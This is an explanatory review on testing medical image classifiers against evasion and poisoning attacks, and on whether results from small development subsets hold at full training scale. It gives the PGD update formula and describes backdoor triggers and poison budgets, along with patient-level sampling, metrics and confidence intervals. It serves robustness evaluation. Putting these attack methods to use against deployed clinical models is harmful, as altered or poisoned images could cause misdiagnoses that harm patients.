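# Training set size and robustness testing in medical imaging: do results from small development sets hold at full scale?

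## The question, the measures, and why development sets are small

A medical image classifier is a program, today usually a neural network, that takes an image such as a chest X-ray and returns a label such as "pneumonia" or "normal". It learns to do this from labeled training images. Robustness testing measures how well the classifier performs when somebody deliberately alters the images it classifies or tampers with the training images. This requires training and attacking many models, so developers often do it on a small part of their data, called the development subset, and then train the final model on the full dataset.

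Suppose a team has 100,000 labelled chest X-rays. It trains a batch of models on 2,000 of them, attacks each model, and uses the settings that held up best to train the final model on all 100,000. The attack results come from the small-sample models, which no hospital will use. Some of those results may also apply to the final model, and the team wants to know which ones before relying on them.

### Evasion and poisoning

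An evasion attack makes a small, deliberate change to an input image so that a trained model misclassifies it, without changing the model itself. A poisoning attack changes the training data so that the resulting model fails in a way the attacker wants. Both terms are standard, and *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, uses them (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025).

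*SoK* (Chang, Liu and colleagues, 2024), a survey of security research on healthcare AI, distinguishes evasion from poisoning by what the attacker must control. Evasion requires control of the images that reach the finished model, while poisoning requires control of some of the training images. The attackers it describes are fairly ordinary people, such as a patient who wants a false positive to move up a surgery waiting list, or a clinician who wants to bill for unnecessary treatment. Evasion gets the most attention, with 43.8% of the studies surveyed.

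Poisoning comes in two forms that need different tests. In a backdoor attack, the attacker puts a chosen mark, the trigger, on some training images, and the model learns to give the attacker's chosen label to any image with that mark. The attacker therefore needs access to both the training data and the image to be misclassified. Triggerless poisoning needs no mark at test time and aims either at particular images or at the model's overall accuracy. For both forms, the size of the attack is either a poison count (the number of poisoned training images) or a poison share (that number divided by the size of the training set). Twenty poisoned images are 1% of a training set of 2,000 images but 0.02% of a set of 100,000.

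### How an evasion attack works

An attacker who could repaint the whole image would always win, so testers set a perturbation bound, written ε, which is the largest change the attack may make. Usually it applies to each pixel separately. The standard attack within such a bound is projected gradient descent, or PGD. Dong, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Survey on Adversarial Attack and Defense for Medical Image Analysis*, give its update, which in slightly simplified notation is:

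xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign( ∇L(xₜ, y) ) )

Here xₜ is the image after t steps and y is its correct label. L is the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer moves away from the correct label. The gradient ∇L shows whether making each pixel brighter or darker would raise the loss. The attack uses only the gradient's sign, moving each pixel by a fixed step α in the direction that raises the loss. It then applies the projection Π, which brings any pixel more than ε from its original value back to that limit, and repeats the process.

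Angelakis and Gomez-Barrero (2026), in *Extending ZACH-ViT to Robust Medical Imaging*, ran PGD against small medical classifiers for ten steps of size ε/4. One of their bounds was ε = 4/255, which is four grey levels on the usual scale of 256, so each step moves a pixel by one level. Ten steps in the same direction would move it ten levels, but the projection limits the total change to four, which a radiologist would be unlikely to notice.

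Computing the gradient requires the model's architecture and weights, and an attack by someone who has both is called a white-box attack. Most outsiders have neither, but they can train or obtain a substitute model, compute the altered image on it, and try that image on the real target. This is called a transfer attack, and it involves a second model with its own training set.

### Clean accuracy, robust accuracy and attack success

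Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that the model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share of all test images that it still classifies correctly under attack. Attack success rate, for evasion, is the share of the correctly classified images that the attack turns into errors. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, define all three in this way and point out that they are tied together:

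robust accuracy = clean accuracy × (1 − attack success rate)

An image counts towards robust accuracy only if the model classified it correctly before the attack and the attack failed, so any two of the three numbers determine the third.

The identity assumes that testers attack only the images the model originally got right. If they attack every image, a few wrong answers may become right by accident. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) compared attack success calculated from the two accuracies with a direct count, using 36 models that classify everyday photographs and 19 kinds of alteration, such as overlaid masks and noise. The calculated figure was too low by about 3 percentage points on average. The error should be smaller for PGD, which pushes every image away from its correct label, but three points is as large as some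 of the differences that testers want to interpret.

Measured robust accuracy also depends on how good the attack is. Finding the exact value would require checking every permitted change to every image, which is infeasible for any realistic network. As Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024) explain in *RobustBlack*, an attack gives an upper bound, because a better attack might find more failures. The choice of ε matters as well. According to *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025), some studies report attack success at one fixed ε and others report the median size of the change that fools the model, which makes their results hard to compare. A curve of robust accuracy over a range of ε avoids this problem.

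For backdoors, attack success instead means the share of images carrying the trigger that the model assigns the attacker's label. The identity above does not apply to it. A backdoored model can have both 90% clean accuracy and near-total backdoor success, because the two scores are measured on different images.

### When the measures disagree

Suppose the team's 2,000-image model has a clean accuracy of 60%, and PGD succeeds against 75% of the images the model classifies correctly. The full-set model has a clean accuracy of 90%, and the same attack succeeds against 80% of its correctly classified images. Out of 1,000 test images, the first model classifies 600 correctly, and the attack succeeds against 450 of them, which leaves 150. The second classifies 900 correctly, and the attack succeeds against 720, which leaves 180.

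| Measure | Model trained on 2,000 | Model trained on 100,000 | Robustness with more data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 60% | 90% | (not a robustness measure) |
| Attack success rate | 75% | 80% | fell |
| Robust accuracy | 15% | 18% | rose |

Both readings are arithmetically correct. The attack overturns a slightly larger share of the full-set model's correct answers, but that model has so many more of them that more survive. The numbers don't have to be finely chosen for this to happen. If clean accuracy is 60% for the small-set model and 90% for the full-set model, and the attack succeeds 75% of the time on the small-set model, any success rate between 75% and 83.3% on the full-set model produces the same contradiction. Clean accuracy normally rises as the training set grows, so a team that compares a small-set model with a full-set model should expect to see this contradiction.

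Djilani and colleagues prefer attack success because robust accuracy depends on both how accurate the model was before the attack and how well it resists. That is a good reason if the question is only about resistance, but a hospital that wants to know how many patients would still get a correct reading under attack needs robust accuracy. It is sensible to report clean accuracy alongside either measure, since a reader can then calculate the other.

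Medical papers often make this impossible. Curl, Ampomah and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, observe that tests of medical models rely largely on attack success, which has no single fixed meaning. They define it as the share of all inputs that the model misclassifies after the attack. By that definition, the small-set model in the example scores 85% and the full-set model 82%, so attack success now falls with more data, where before it rose. Djilani and colleagues count every image whose predicted label changes, whether or not the first prediction was right. The small-set model could then score from 45% to 85%, depending on how many of the 400 images it initially misclassified change label. When a model is weak, as small-set models often are, the choice of denominator can affect the result more than the attack does.

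Angelakis and Gomez-Barrero found a disagreement of this kind with real medical images. They compared four compact networks on seven small-image medical datasets, using several attacks, including the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which is roughly PGD with a single step. One network, ABMIL, retained 31% of its clean score under FGSM, more than any of the others. Their own network, ZACH-ViT, retained 23%. But when they ranked the networks by their remaining scores, ZACH-ViT came first on average and ABMIL came last, because ABMIL had started from a lower clean score on most of the datasets. The scores were F1 and area under the curve, not plain accuracy. Every model had the same kind of training set, so the comparison does not show what more data would do.

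### Why development sets are small

Sometimes a team has only a small dataset. In *Deep learning approaches for classification tasks in medical X-ray, MRI, and ultrasound*, Laçi, Sevrani and Iqbal (2025) reviewed 80 classification studies published between 2014 and 2024. Half used between 1,000 and 10,000 images, and only five (6.25%) used more than 100,000, so the imagined team has an unusually large amount of data. In *Project Imaging-X*, Tang, Deng and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 1,000 open medical imaging datasets and found that most hold only thousands of images, while the big collections of ordinary photographs contain billions.

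Labels are a large part of the reason. Anyone can label a photograph of a cat, but a chest X-ray needs a radiologist, and preferably more than one. Kulkarni, Gawali and Kharat (2021), in *Key Technology Considerations in Developing and Deploying Machine Learning Models*, cite a study of chest radiographs in which radiologists agreed on 41.8% of cases after their first independent readings and on 96.8% after they had discussed and settled the differences. Few teams can afford that for 100,000 images. A common substitute is software that extracts labels from the written reports, which is cheap but misses whatever the radiologist did not write down. A team may well end up with a few thousand carefully labelled images and a great many roughly labelled ones, and it is natural to develop on the careful ones. (The subset then differs from the full set in more than size.)

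For rare diseases, the number of patients limits the size of a dataset, even when funding is available. *Deep learning applications in osteosarcoma MRI* summarises studies of a rare bone cancer that had between 7 and 286 patients each. Some of these studies report more than 80,000 images because one scan yields many slices. Slices from the same patient are very similar, so 80,000 images from about 200 people are much less varied than 80,000 images from different people. Even large datasets contain relatively few examples of a rare condition. A condition present in 1% of the team's X-rays appears in 1,000 of the 100,000 and in about 20 of the 2,000.

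Privacy concerns also keep development sets small. Kulkarni and colleagues list European, American and Singaporean data protection laws that restrict sharing patient data or moving it across borders, so images often stay scattered among the hospitals that took them. *Navigating the unseen peril* (2024) cites a finding that 63% of patients object to the use of their data for AI.

Even a team that already has 100,000 labelled images may still test on 2,000, because poisoning tests require repeated training. An evasion test can reuse a trained model, but each poisoning test needs a new one because poison acts during training. If the team compares 10 configurations, repeats each with 5 random seeds (the starting numbers that fix the chance elements of training) and tries 4 poison budgets, it needs 10 × 5 × 4 = 200 trainings. On the subset, one pass through the data for all 200 covers 400,000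 images, the same number as one pass for four trainings on the full set. On the full set, one pass for all 200 covers 20 million.

Adversarial training, the best-known defence against evasion, multiplies the computation again. It trains the model on attacked versions of the images so that the model learns to resist them. In the formulation that Dong and colleagues give, each update first searches for the most damaging permitted change to the images, then adjusts the weights to cope with it. If the search is PGD with k steps, each step needs one forward and backward pass through the network to obtain a gradient, and the weight update needs one more, so the passes per update rise by a factor of about k + 1. With ten steps, adversarially training one model on the full set takes about as much computation as 11 ordinary trainings on the full set, or 550 on the subset.

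Published experiments show the same pressure. Angelakis and Gomez-Barrero trained four networks on seven datasets with five seeds, for a total of 140 models, using 50 training images per class. They were studying data scarcity itself, not piloting a larger model. Outside medicine, Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues trained 192 networks to cover their combinations of architecture, defence and image resolution, on datasets of 4,500 to 17,411 images. Studies that vary many things at once tend to use small datasets, as do development teams with deadlines.

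### Three different sizes

"We tested on a small dataset" can mean three things, and they have different consequences.

In the team's case, the size of the training set changes from 2,000 to 100,000. A different training set produces a different model with different weaknesses.

The size of the test set determines how precisely a team can measure a model's scores, but it doesn't affect the model itself. Across the studies that *Diagnosis of knee meniscal injuries using artificial intelligence* reviews, the median training set had 583 images and the median test set about 155. On 155 test images, the difference between 15% and 18% robust accuracy is about five images. A team that shrinks its test set along with its training set will struggle to tell a real change from chance, and there is seldom a reason to do it, since attacking a test image takes far less computation than training a model.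 Angelakis and Gomez-Barrero cut their training sets to 50 images per class but left the test sets at their original size, which is the better practice.

The third size is the amount of data the attacker holds. In a transfer attack, this is the data used to build the substitute model, and Chang and colleagues describe attackers with partial knowledge who work from auxiliary datasets and models of their own. In a poisoning attack, it includes the images the attacker inserts into the training set. Testers can easily overlook this quantity because they act as both developer and attacker. A hospital that collects fifty times more X-rays does not thereby give the attacker fifty times more. But if a team trains its target and its substitute on the same 2,000 images, and later trains both on the same 100,000, it has increased both the developer's data and the attacker's, and it cannot separate their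 effects.

### Level, ranking and direction

Whether a small-set result holds on the full set depends on how strong a conclusion the team draws from it. A conclusion about level is about how high a score is, for example that robust accuracy under a given attack is 15%. A conclusion about ranking is about which of several options is best. A conclusion about direction, the most modest of the three, is only about whether a change helps or harms.

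Suppose that on 2,000 images the undefended model has a robust accuracy of 5%, defence A raises it to 15% and defence B raises it to 12%. On 100,000 images the corresponding figures are 8%, 18% and 21%. All three levels have changed, and so has the ranking, since B now beats A. The direction of each defence's effect is the same, because both still improve robust accuracy.

On any one measure, if the levels carry over, so does the ranking, and if the complete ranking carries over, including the undefended model, so does the direction of each change. Neither implication holds in reverse. A ranking is only as reliable as its narrowest gap. The three-point gap between A and B is easier to overturn than the ten-point gap between A and no defence, and with ten configurations in the comparison, some gaps will probably be narrower still.

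Anyone stating how often an attack would succeed against the finished product needs a level. A team choosing among its ten configurations needs a ranking, or at least the top of one, and a team deciding whether a defence is worthwhile can start with the direction. All of them also have to name the measure, because in the example of the two X-ray models even the direction, whether more training data helps or harms, differed between attack success and robust accuracy.

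## Drawing the subsets and allowing for chance

The team with 100,000 chest X-rays wants to know what changes when a classifier trains on all of them instead of on 2,000. A fair comparison changes only the number of training images, but a carelessly drawn subset also changes the mix of patients, the length of training and sometimes the test itself. Results also differ by chance, sometimes by more than the effect the team is looking for.

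### Drawing by patient

The team should divide patients, not images, into a training pool, a validation set for choosing settings, and a test set. Hospitals often X-ray the same person several times. *Vulnerability Analysis of Chest X-Ray Image Classification Against Adversarial Attacks* (2018) reports that ChestX-ray14, a widely used public collection, has 112,120 images from 30,805 patients, or about 3.6 images per patient. Splitting by image puts many patients in both the training pool and the test set, and a model may then do well on a test image because it has already trained on the same patient's ribs and pacemaker.

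This leak does extra damage in a comparison across sizes because it grows with the training set. Suppose the team has 110,000 images and sets aside 10,000 at random for testing. For a test image from a patient with four X-rays, the chance that at least one of the other three is among the 100,000 training images is above 99.9%, compared with about 5% for a random training subset of 2,000. The full-set model therefore gains clean accuracy on patients whose other images were in its training set, and the team would attribute the gain to having more data. The effect on robust accuracy is harder to predict.

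The subset should also be drawn by patient, keeping all of each chosen patient's images. Drawing 2,000 images individually from ChestX-ray14 would give nearly 2,000 different patients, while drawing by patient until the subset reaches 2,000 images would give about 550. Drawing by patient keeps the number of images per patient the same as in the full collection, so patients and images increase by the same factor between the subset and the full collection. A subset of individually drawn images is more varied than its size suggests, which makes small training sets look better than they are.

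Within that draw, the share of each diagnosis and each hospital should match the full set. An unrestricted draw expected to contain 20 images of a rare condition could easily contain 12 or 28. The hospital matters because a change of source can outweigh any effect of size. Ghamizi, Cordy and colleagues (2022), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Chest X-ray Classification*, attacked models of one architecture trained on different public collections, using PGD with ε = 1/255 and 25 steps. All the test images came from ChestX-ray14. Under this attack, the model trained on ChestX-ray14 (about 112,000 images) gave the right top label for 13.78% of the test images, compared with 1.62% for the model trained on CheXpert (224,000 images).

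The two collections differ in their patients and in the software that extracted their labels, as well as in size, so comparing them doesn't show that doubling the data ruins robustness. A third model, trained on a merger of three collections, scored 4.78%, well below the ChestX-ray14 model despite having far more training images. A team that develops on one hospital's scans and then trains on scans from five hospitals also can't separate the effect of size from the effects of other differences in the data.

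Each larger training set should contain the smaller ones. To plot results against training set size, the team can draw 2,000 images, add patients until it has 10,000, and add more until it has 50,000. Each step only adds images, so a batch of mislabelled scans in the smallest set stays in the larger ones. With separate draws, the batch could be present at one size and absent at the next.

Researchers should test every model on the same images and should not use those images to choose settings. Ghamizi and colleagues also show how much results can depend on the test images. Their ChestX-ray14 model scored 13.78% on images from its own collection, 34.38% on CheXpert images and 3.31% on PadChest images, with the same weights and attack settings each time.

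The attack must also stay the same and be strong enough at every size. In one experiment by Ghamizi and colleagues, robust accuracy for the top label rose from 3.84% to 8.06% as the perturbation bound grew. That can't happen with a perfect attack, since a larger bound permits every change that a smaller one does. They suspect that 25 steps were too few to search the larger space. If an attack falls short by different amounts on the small-set and full-set models, part of the measured difference between them comes from the attack. Running the attack with more steps on a few models of each size would help check for this and takes little compute.

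Finally, the training settings should be made comparable, but copying them from one size to another is not always fair. A learning rate (the size of each weight update) that suits 2,000 images may be poor for 100,000, so a team that tunes on the subset and reuses the result can handicap the full-set model without noticing. The team should run the same number of tuning trials at each size, judged on validation images, or at least try a few values around the copied one and report that they made little difference.

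### When one X-ray shows several diseases

Matching the share of each diagnosis is enough if every image has one label, but chest X-rays often have more than one. Images in ChestX-ray14 can have up to three of 14 disease labels, and some pairs of diseases often occur together while others almost never do.

To allow for this, Ghamizi and colleagues use k-robust accuracy, the share of the model's k most probable labels under attack that match the top k true labels. For k = 1, this is ordinary robust accuracy. When the attack on each model was computed using that model's own weights, the ChestX-ray14 model was the most robust for k = 1, but the PadChest model was clearly ahead for k = 3, at 34.94% against 21.41%. The ranking therefore changed with k, although the models, attack and test images were the same.

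They then made the attack more dangerous by counting how often each pair of diseases occurs together in ChestX-ray14 and aiming PGD at labels that rarely accompany the model's top prediction. A wrong label that rarely occurs with the right one could lead a doctor to choose quite different treatment, while one that usually occurs with it may mislead the doctor less. Robust accuracy for the top label fell from 13.78% to 2.69% for the ChestX-ray14 model, and the k = 3 score fell from 32.12% to 11.12% for the merged model.

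Ghamizi and colleagues did not vary the size of the training set, so the effects of using subsets have to be inferred. Fourteen diseases make 91 pairs. A pair found in 0.05% of images appears 50 times in 100,000 images but on average once in a random subset of 2,000, and about 37% of such subsets would have no example. A model trained on a small subset may therefore have no examples of combinations that the full-set model learns. If the team also recounts the pairs on the subset, a rare pair that is missing looks the same as an impossible one, and the attack's targets change with the size of the subset.

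The team can avoid the second problem by counting pairs once, on the full training pool, and using those counts throughout. It can only partly fix the first problem. It can match the shares of the common pairs when it draws the subset, but no draw of 2,000 can adequately represent a pair expected to appear only once. The team should list the pairs with too few examples and draw no conclusions about them from the subset.

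Reducing the task to "disease or no disease" avoids the difficulty, and 9 of the 16 chest X-ray studies that Ghamizi and colleagues reviewed did this. But this binary task is easier than the one many hospital systems perform. Ghamizi and colleagues argue that binary tests overstate robustness, because models with many labels are easier to attack.

### Equal epochs or equal updates

A neural network trains on small batches of images, and its weights are updated after each batch. An epoch is one pass through the whole training set. With batches of 32, an epoch takes 63 updates on a subset of 2,000 images and 3,125 on the full set of 100,000. Twenty epochs therefore take 1,260 updates on the subset and 62,500 on the full set.

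If a team uses 20 epochs for both the subset and the full set, the full-set model trains on 50 times as many images and for about 50 times as long. Fixing the number of updates removes the difference in training length, but the subset model then repeats each image about 50 times as often as the full-set model does.

| What the team holds equal | On 2,000 images | On 100,000 images | What the comparison measures |
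|---|---|---|---|
| 20 epochs | 1,260 updates | 62,500 updates | More images and longer training together |
| 1,260 updates | 20 epochs | 0.4 epochs | More varied images in a short training; the full-set model never sees 60% of its data |
| 62,500 updates | About 990 epochs | 20 epochs | More varied images in a long training; the small-set model sees each image about 990 times |
| Training to convergence | Until validation stops improving | Until validation stops improving | The best model the team can get from each set |

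None of these comparisons is correct for every purpose. Training to convergence is closest to what a hospital would receive, since no sensible team deploys a model that it stopped training too early or trained far too long. In *On the role of deep learning model complexity in adversarial robustness*, Rodriguez, Nayak and colleagues (2022) used a version of this approach, training with batches of 32 and keeping the weights with the highest validation accuracy. But clean accuracy and robust accuracy may peak at different times, so the team has to state which one it uses to decide when to stop training, and apply the same rule at both sizes.

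To find out why the two models differ, the team needs to train on the subset for as many updates as on the full set. Suppose robust accuracy is 15% for the subset after 1,260 updates and 18% for the full set after 62,500. If training on the subset for 62,500 updates gives 11%, then longer training lowered accuracy by 4 points and more images raised it by 7, for a net gain of 3. If the learning rate falls on a schedule, the team has to lengthen the schedule to match the longer run. This extra run takes as much compute as training on the full set, so a team would do it for one or two configurations and not for all ten.

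For poisoning tests, the choice also affects how often the model is trained on each poisoned image. Training for 20 epochs uses each one 20 times, on either the subset or the full set. Training for 62,500 updates on the subset uses each one about 990 times.

### Copies are not new images

Augmentation means training on altered copies of the images, such as rotated, flipped or cropped versions. It often helps, but it adds no patients and no new examples of disease. Some studies still count the copies in the dataset size, as with a tuberculosis set that grew from 1,369 images to 14,000.

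Drawing subsets at random from files that include copies of the same images makes comparisons across sizes nearly meaningless. Suppose a team has 1,400 original images and nine copies of each, or 14,000 files in all. A random draw of 2,000 files will include at least one version of about 1,100 of the originals. Going from 2,000 files to 14,000 therefore increases the number of files sevenfold but the number of different originals by only about 27%. If robustness hardly changes, the team has learned little about what more data would do.

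Augmented copies are a worse problem when they fall on both sides of a split. If the team augments first and then puts a random fifth of the files in the test set, nearly every test image has a rotated or flipped copy in the training set. A model can then achieve high clean accuracy by memorizing training images. The team needs to split the patients first, then draw the subset, and only then augment the training images, with the same recipe at each size. The reported size should be the number of original images, along with the number of patients.

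### Chance in the test images

Suppose an attack succeeds on 90 of 100 images. Another 100 images from the same hospitals might have given 86 or 93. A confidence interval expresses this uncertainty, and the Wilson interval is a good one for proportions:

( p + z²/2n ± z · √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ) / ( 1 + z²/n )

Here p is the observed proportion, n is the number of images, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. For p = 0.9 and n = 100, the centre is 0.885 and the half-width is 0.060, so the interval runs from about 83% to 94%. With the same p and 1,000 images, it runs from about 88% to 92%. Using ten times as many images makes the interval about three times narrower, because the width shrinks with the square root of n.

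André, Heitz and colleagues (2026), in *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis*, tested such intervals by simulation. They took 19 models on each of 12 medical classification tasks, generated up to 10,000 artificial test sets from each model's fitted outputs, and counted how often each type of interval contained the true value. For accuracy on ten images, the Wilson interval came close to the intended 95%, while the usual bootstrap, which resamples the test set, reached 91%. Above about 25 images the difference hardly mattered. A typical classification test needed about 250 cases to narrow the interval to 10 points. The scores were for unaltered images, but attack success is a proportion like accuracy, so the Wilson formula applies to it too. It doesn't apply to F1 or the area under the curve, for which a bootstrap is the usual choice.

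The textbook interval, p ± z√(p(1 − p)/n), did poorly in the same simulations. It fails most visibly when an attack always works, because its width is then zero. Ghamizi and colleagues cite two early chest X-ray studies that reported exactly 100% success. For 100 successes in 100 attempts, the Wilson interval runs from 96% to 100%.

For attack success, n counts only the images the model got right before the attack, not the whole test set. The formula also assumes independent images, but several images of one patient are not independent. In the worst case, where all of a patient's images give the same result, 1,000 images at 3.6 per patient carry only as much information as about 275 independent images, and the interval around 90% widens to roughly 86% to 93%. Using one test image per patient solves this.

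The difference between two models needs its own interval. In the earlier example of the two X-ray models, 150 of 1,000 test images survived the attack on the small-set model and 180 on the full-set model, a difference of 3 points. The team tested both models on the same images, so only the images on which the models disagree matter. If 80 images survived on the full-set model alone and 50 on the small-set model alone, the 95% interval for the difference runs from about 1 to 5 points. With separate test sets, it would run from just below zero to about 6 points, and the team couldn't say that more data had helped. The narrower interval is a practical reason to keep one test set, which takes no extra work.

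Medical studies often use few images. In the evasion case study of their healthcare security survey, Chang and colleagues attacked 100 correctly classified test images, a number they describe as in line with existing work. The model still classified 5% of them correctly under untargeted PGD with ε = 8/255, and 32% under a version that aimed at a chosen wrong label. The Wilson intervals are about 2% to 11% and 24% to 42%, which are narrow enough to show that the model is vulnerable but too wide to detect a change of a few percentage points. Selecting only images the model already gets right also makes it harder to compare models trained on different amounts of data. A weak model trained on a small set probably gets the easier images right, so its 100 images would differ from the full-set model's. It is better to attack the whole shared test set.

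### Chance in the training

The Wilson interval describes the performance of one trained model. If the team trains again with another random seed, or on another 2,000 images, it gets a different model, and the interval does not measure how much the two would differ. André and colleagues make the same distinction between the performance of a finished model and the variability of the whole learning procedure. A hospital that has already bought a model needs to know how that model performs, but a team using a subset to predict the results of a larger training run also needs to know how much the procedure varies.

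Rodriguez and colleagues give some idea of how much results vary by chance. They split each of three medical datasets at random ten times, trained each network ten times, and attacked about 150 test images per class. On skin images with two classes, ResNet-32 averaged 95.07% accuracy on clean images (standard deviation 1.48 points) and 41.83% under PGD (standard deviation 15.77 points). Testing on only 300 images accounts for a standard deviation of about 3 points under attack, so nearly all of the rest must come from the random seeds and the splits. Two of the ten networks with almost the same clean accuracy could easily score 25% and 55% under attack.

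Even the average of ten such runs is uncertain by about 11 points either way, so the larger ResNet-50's average of 43.63% under the same attack isn't evidence that it was more robust than ResNet-32. The spread can also be much smaller. On chest X-rays, the smallest network in the study varied by only 2.31 points. A team therefore has to measure the spread in its own results.

Rodriguez and colleagues changed the split and the training run together, so their figures don't show how much each contributed. Separating the two effects requires several subsets and several seeds on each. Suppose the team draws five subsets of 2,000 and trains three models on each, using different seeds. At equal epochs, all 15 models together take less than a third of the compute of one full-set training run. Suppose also that robust accuracy has a standard deviation of 4 points among models that share a subset,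 which is the effect of the seed, and that the five subset averages have a standard deviation of 6 points. Some seed variation remains in those averages, so the team subtracts its variance: 6² − 4²/3 ≈ 31. The square root, about 5.5 points, is the effect of which patients entered the subset.

In this example, running 15 seeds on a single subset would have been a bad use of the same computation. The average would have seemed accurate to about 1 point, but its real standard error, including the variation between subsets, would have been about 5.6 points. Using five subsets with three seeds each reduces the standard error to 2.7 points. Five subsets still give only a rough estimate of the variation between subsets, and the true standard deviation could be anywhere from 0.6 to 2.9 times the observed one. The choice of test images adds further uncertainty that these figures don't include, because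 all 15 models were tested on the same images.

Poisoning tests also require drawing a sample of images to poison. Chang and colleagues repeated most of their poisoning experiments five times, several of them with a fresh random subset. Five repetitions is a reasonable minimum when each one requires training the model again, but a team that changes only the poisoned images still has one draw of the clean ones.

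When the team compares several sizes, it should repeat the whole nested series, starting each time from a new subset of 2,000 images. Two subsets of 2,000 drawn from the full 100,000 share only about 40 images. Two subsets of 50,000 share about half of theirs, so their scores will agree more closely than scores from separate patients would. At 100,000, every run uses the full set, and the team can vary only the seed. A smaller spread at the larger sizes is therefore partly a result of the overlap and doesn't prove that large training sets give more stable robustness.

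## Testing evasion with full access to the model

A white-box test needs no substitute model, so a poor substitute cannot make the target look safe. To test the effect of training set size, one could train one model on 2,000 X-rays and another on 100,000, then attack both. Kovalev and Voynov (2019), in *Influence of Control Parameters and the Size of Biomedical Image Datasets*, did something similar with medical images and found no dependence on training set size. Sun, Zhu and Lin (2019), in *Towards Understanding Adversarial Examples Systematically*, used small non-medical images and found that resistance to attack first fell and then rose as the training set grew. Both experiments have weaknesses, and theory gives reasons to expect that resistance could either rise or fall with more data.

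### A medical test that found no effect

Kovalev and Voynov built eight classification tasks from chest X-rays and histology images (stained tissue under a microscope). They trained one network for each task, all with the standard InceptionV3 architecture.

| Task | Classes | Images | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy chest X-rays | Ages 20–35 or 50–70 | 200,000 | 98% |
| Healthy chest X-rays | Three age groups from 17 to 80 | 550,080 | 83% |
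| X-rays of the aorta | Rotated or normal | 27,000 | 78% |
| Chest X-rays | Tuberculosis or normal | 28,000 | 82% |
| Ovary tissue | Tumour or normal | 96,000 | 92% |
| Thyroid tissue | Tumour or normal | 96,000 | 94% |
| Ovary and thyroid tissue | Organ, and tumour or normal | 192,000 | 91% |
| Breast tissue | Tumour or normal | 125,000 | 97% |

They trained on 80% of the images in each task and attacked the other 20% with PGD, at ten perturbation bounds from ε = 0.02 to ε = 0.20. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so these bounds allow changes of about 5 to 51 grey levels out of 256. Attack success counts only images that the model classified correctly before the attack.

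The size test used only the breast tissue images. Kovalev and Voynov retrained the network on increasingly large samples of these images and attacked it after each retraining. They had expected attack success to depend on training set size, but concluded that their results gave no reason to believe it did. They plot the results as a curve, and the text doesn't give the set sizes or the success rates.

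This does not establish that size makes no difference, because the paper reports no repeated trainings or confidence intervals. The ten repetitions it mentions are the ten values of ε. In experiments by Rodriguez and colleagues, accuracy under PGD varied between training runs with a standard deviation of about 2 to 16 points. If the breast models varied as much, two single models would have to differ by roughly 6 to 44 points before chance became an unlikely explanation. A steady trend over several sizes would be easier to detect, but an effect of a few points could still easily be missed.

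How they enlarged the set also matters. The 125,000 breast images are small tiles cut from 500 slides, an average of 250 per slide. If the tiles were drawn at random, a subset of 2,000 would already cover about 491 of the slides. Going from 2,000 tiles to 100,000 would then add many more pieces of the same tissue and almost no new slides, whereas a hospital that goes from 2,000 X-rays to 100,000 mostly adds new patients. Kovalev and Voynov also say they balanced the classes when they split the data, but they don't mention keeping each slide's tiles together, so the attacked tiles probably came from slides that the network had trained on.

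The result may not apply to X-rays. In the same study, attack success rose less with ε on histology images than on X-rays. Kovalev and Voynov suggest that a chest X-ray has a fixed anatomical layout, while tissue is closer to a texture without a shape, and this difference could matter here.

### Signs of a weak attack

On the X-rays of the aorta, attack success fell as ε grew, so the attack was missing failures that it had found at a smaller ε. The chest X-ray tests by Ghamizi and colleagues showed the same sign of an imperfect attack. Kovalev and Voynov suggest that their fixed step size may have carried some images past the region where the network gives a wrong label.

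Their version of PGD also differs from the standard one. Voynov and Kovalev (2020), in *The stability of neural networks under condition of adversarial attacks*, a follow-up with the same architecture and the same values of ε, give the update as:

xₖ₊₁ = clip( xₖ − α · ∇p(xₖ) )

In this formula, p is the probability that the network gives to the image's original class, α is a fixed learning rate, and the clip serves as the projection in the standard formula. (The 2019 paper prints the clip around the gradient instead, which is probably a misprint.) Because the formula uses the gradient itself and not just its sign, a small gradient produces a small step, and the attack may run out of steps before it reaches the wrong label.

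In the follow-up, this attack (PGD) succeeded on fewer than 80% of the images in six of eight tasks, even at ε = 0.20, which lets each pixel change by up to a fifth of its range. The Carlini–Wagner attack (CW), which searches for the smallest change that causes an error, did better in nearly every comparison at the same per-pixel limits. The follow-up left out breast tissue and did not vary the training set size, so it doesn't show how much the earlier size test underestimated vulnerability. It still makes the null result harder to trust, because an attack that stalls at every training set size could also produce a flat curve.

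A very strong attack can also produce a flat curve. If it succeeds on 99% of images at every training set size, any difference between sizes is hidden. This is called saturation, and it's a real risk for an undefended network at ε = 0.20. *Adversarial robustness of a U-Net-based model observer for CT protocol optimization* (2026), which describes single-step attacks on a network that judges CT image quality, suggests where the useful range of ε may lie. The attacks' success rate rose quickly between ε of about 0.002 and 0.05, up to about 75%, and above roughly 0.2 the images were badly distorted. If the breast models behaved similarly, only two of Kovalev and Voynov's ten values (0.02 and 0.04) fell in the range where two models are easiest to tell apart. A different network and attack could have a different range, so a team should find its own by trying small values of ε first.

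### Confidence above 0.95

Kovalev and Voynov also sorted the images into ten bins by the network's confidence (the probability it gave to its chosen class), from 0.50 to 1.00. Attack success dropped sharply for images above 0.95, most clearly in the ovary task and the combined ovary and thyroid task. They suggest that a confidently classified image sits inside a larger region of its class, so the attack has to change it more.

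The unsigned attack's slow progress on confident images may also explain some of the apparent resistance above 0.95. With two classes, the gradient of p equals p(1 − p) times the gradient of the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). The factor p(1 − p) is 0.19 at a confidence of 0.75 but only 0.0099 at 0.99, so for the same log-odds gradient, the attack takes steps about 19 times smaller on the more confident image. Attacking the same images with signed steps, or with CW, would show how much of the resistance is due to this slow progress.

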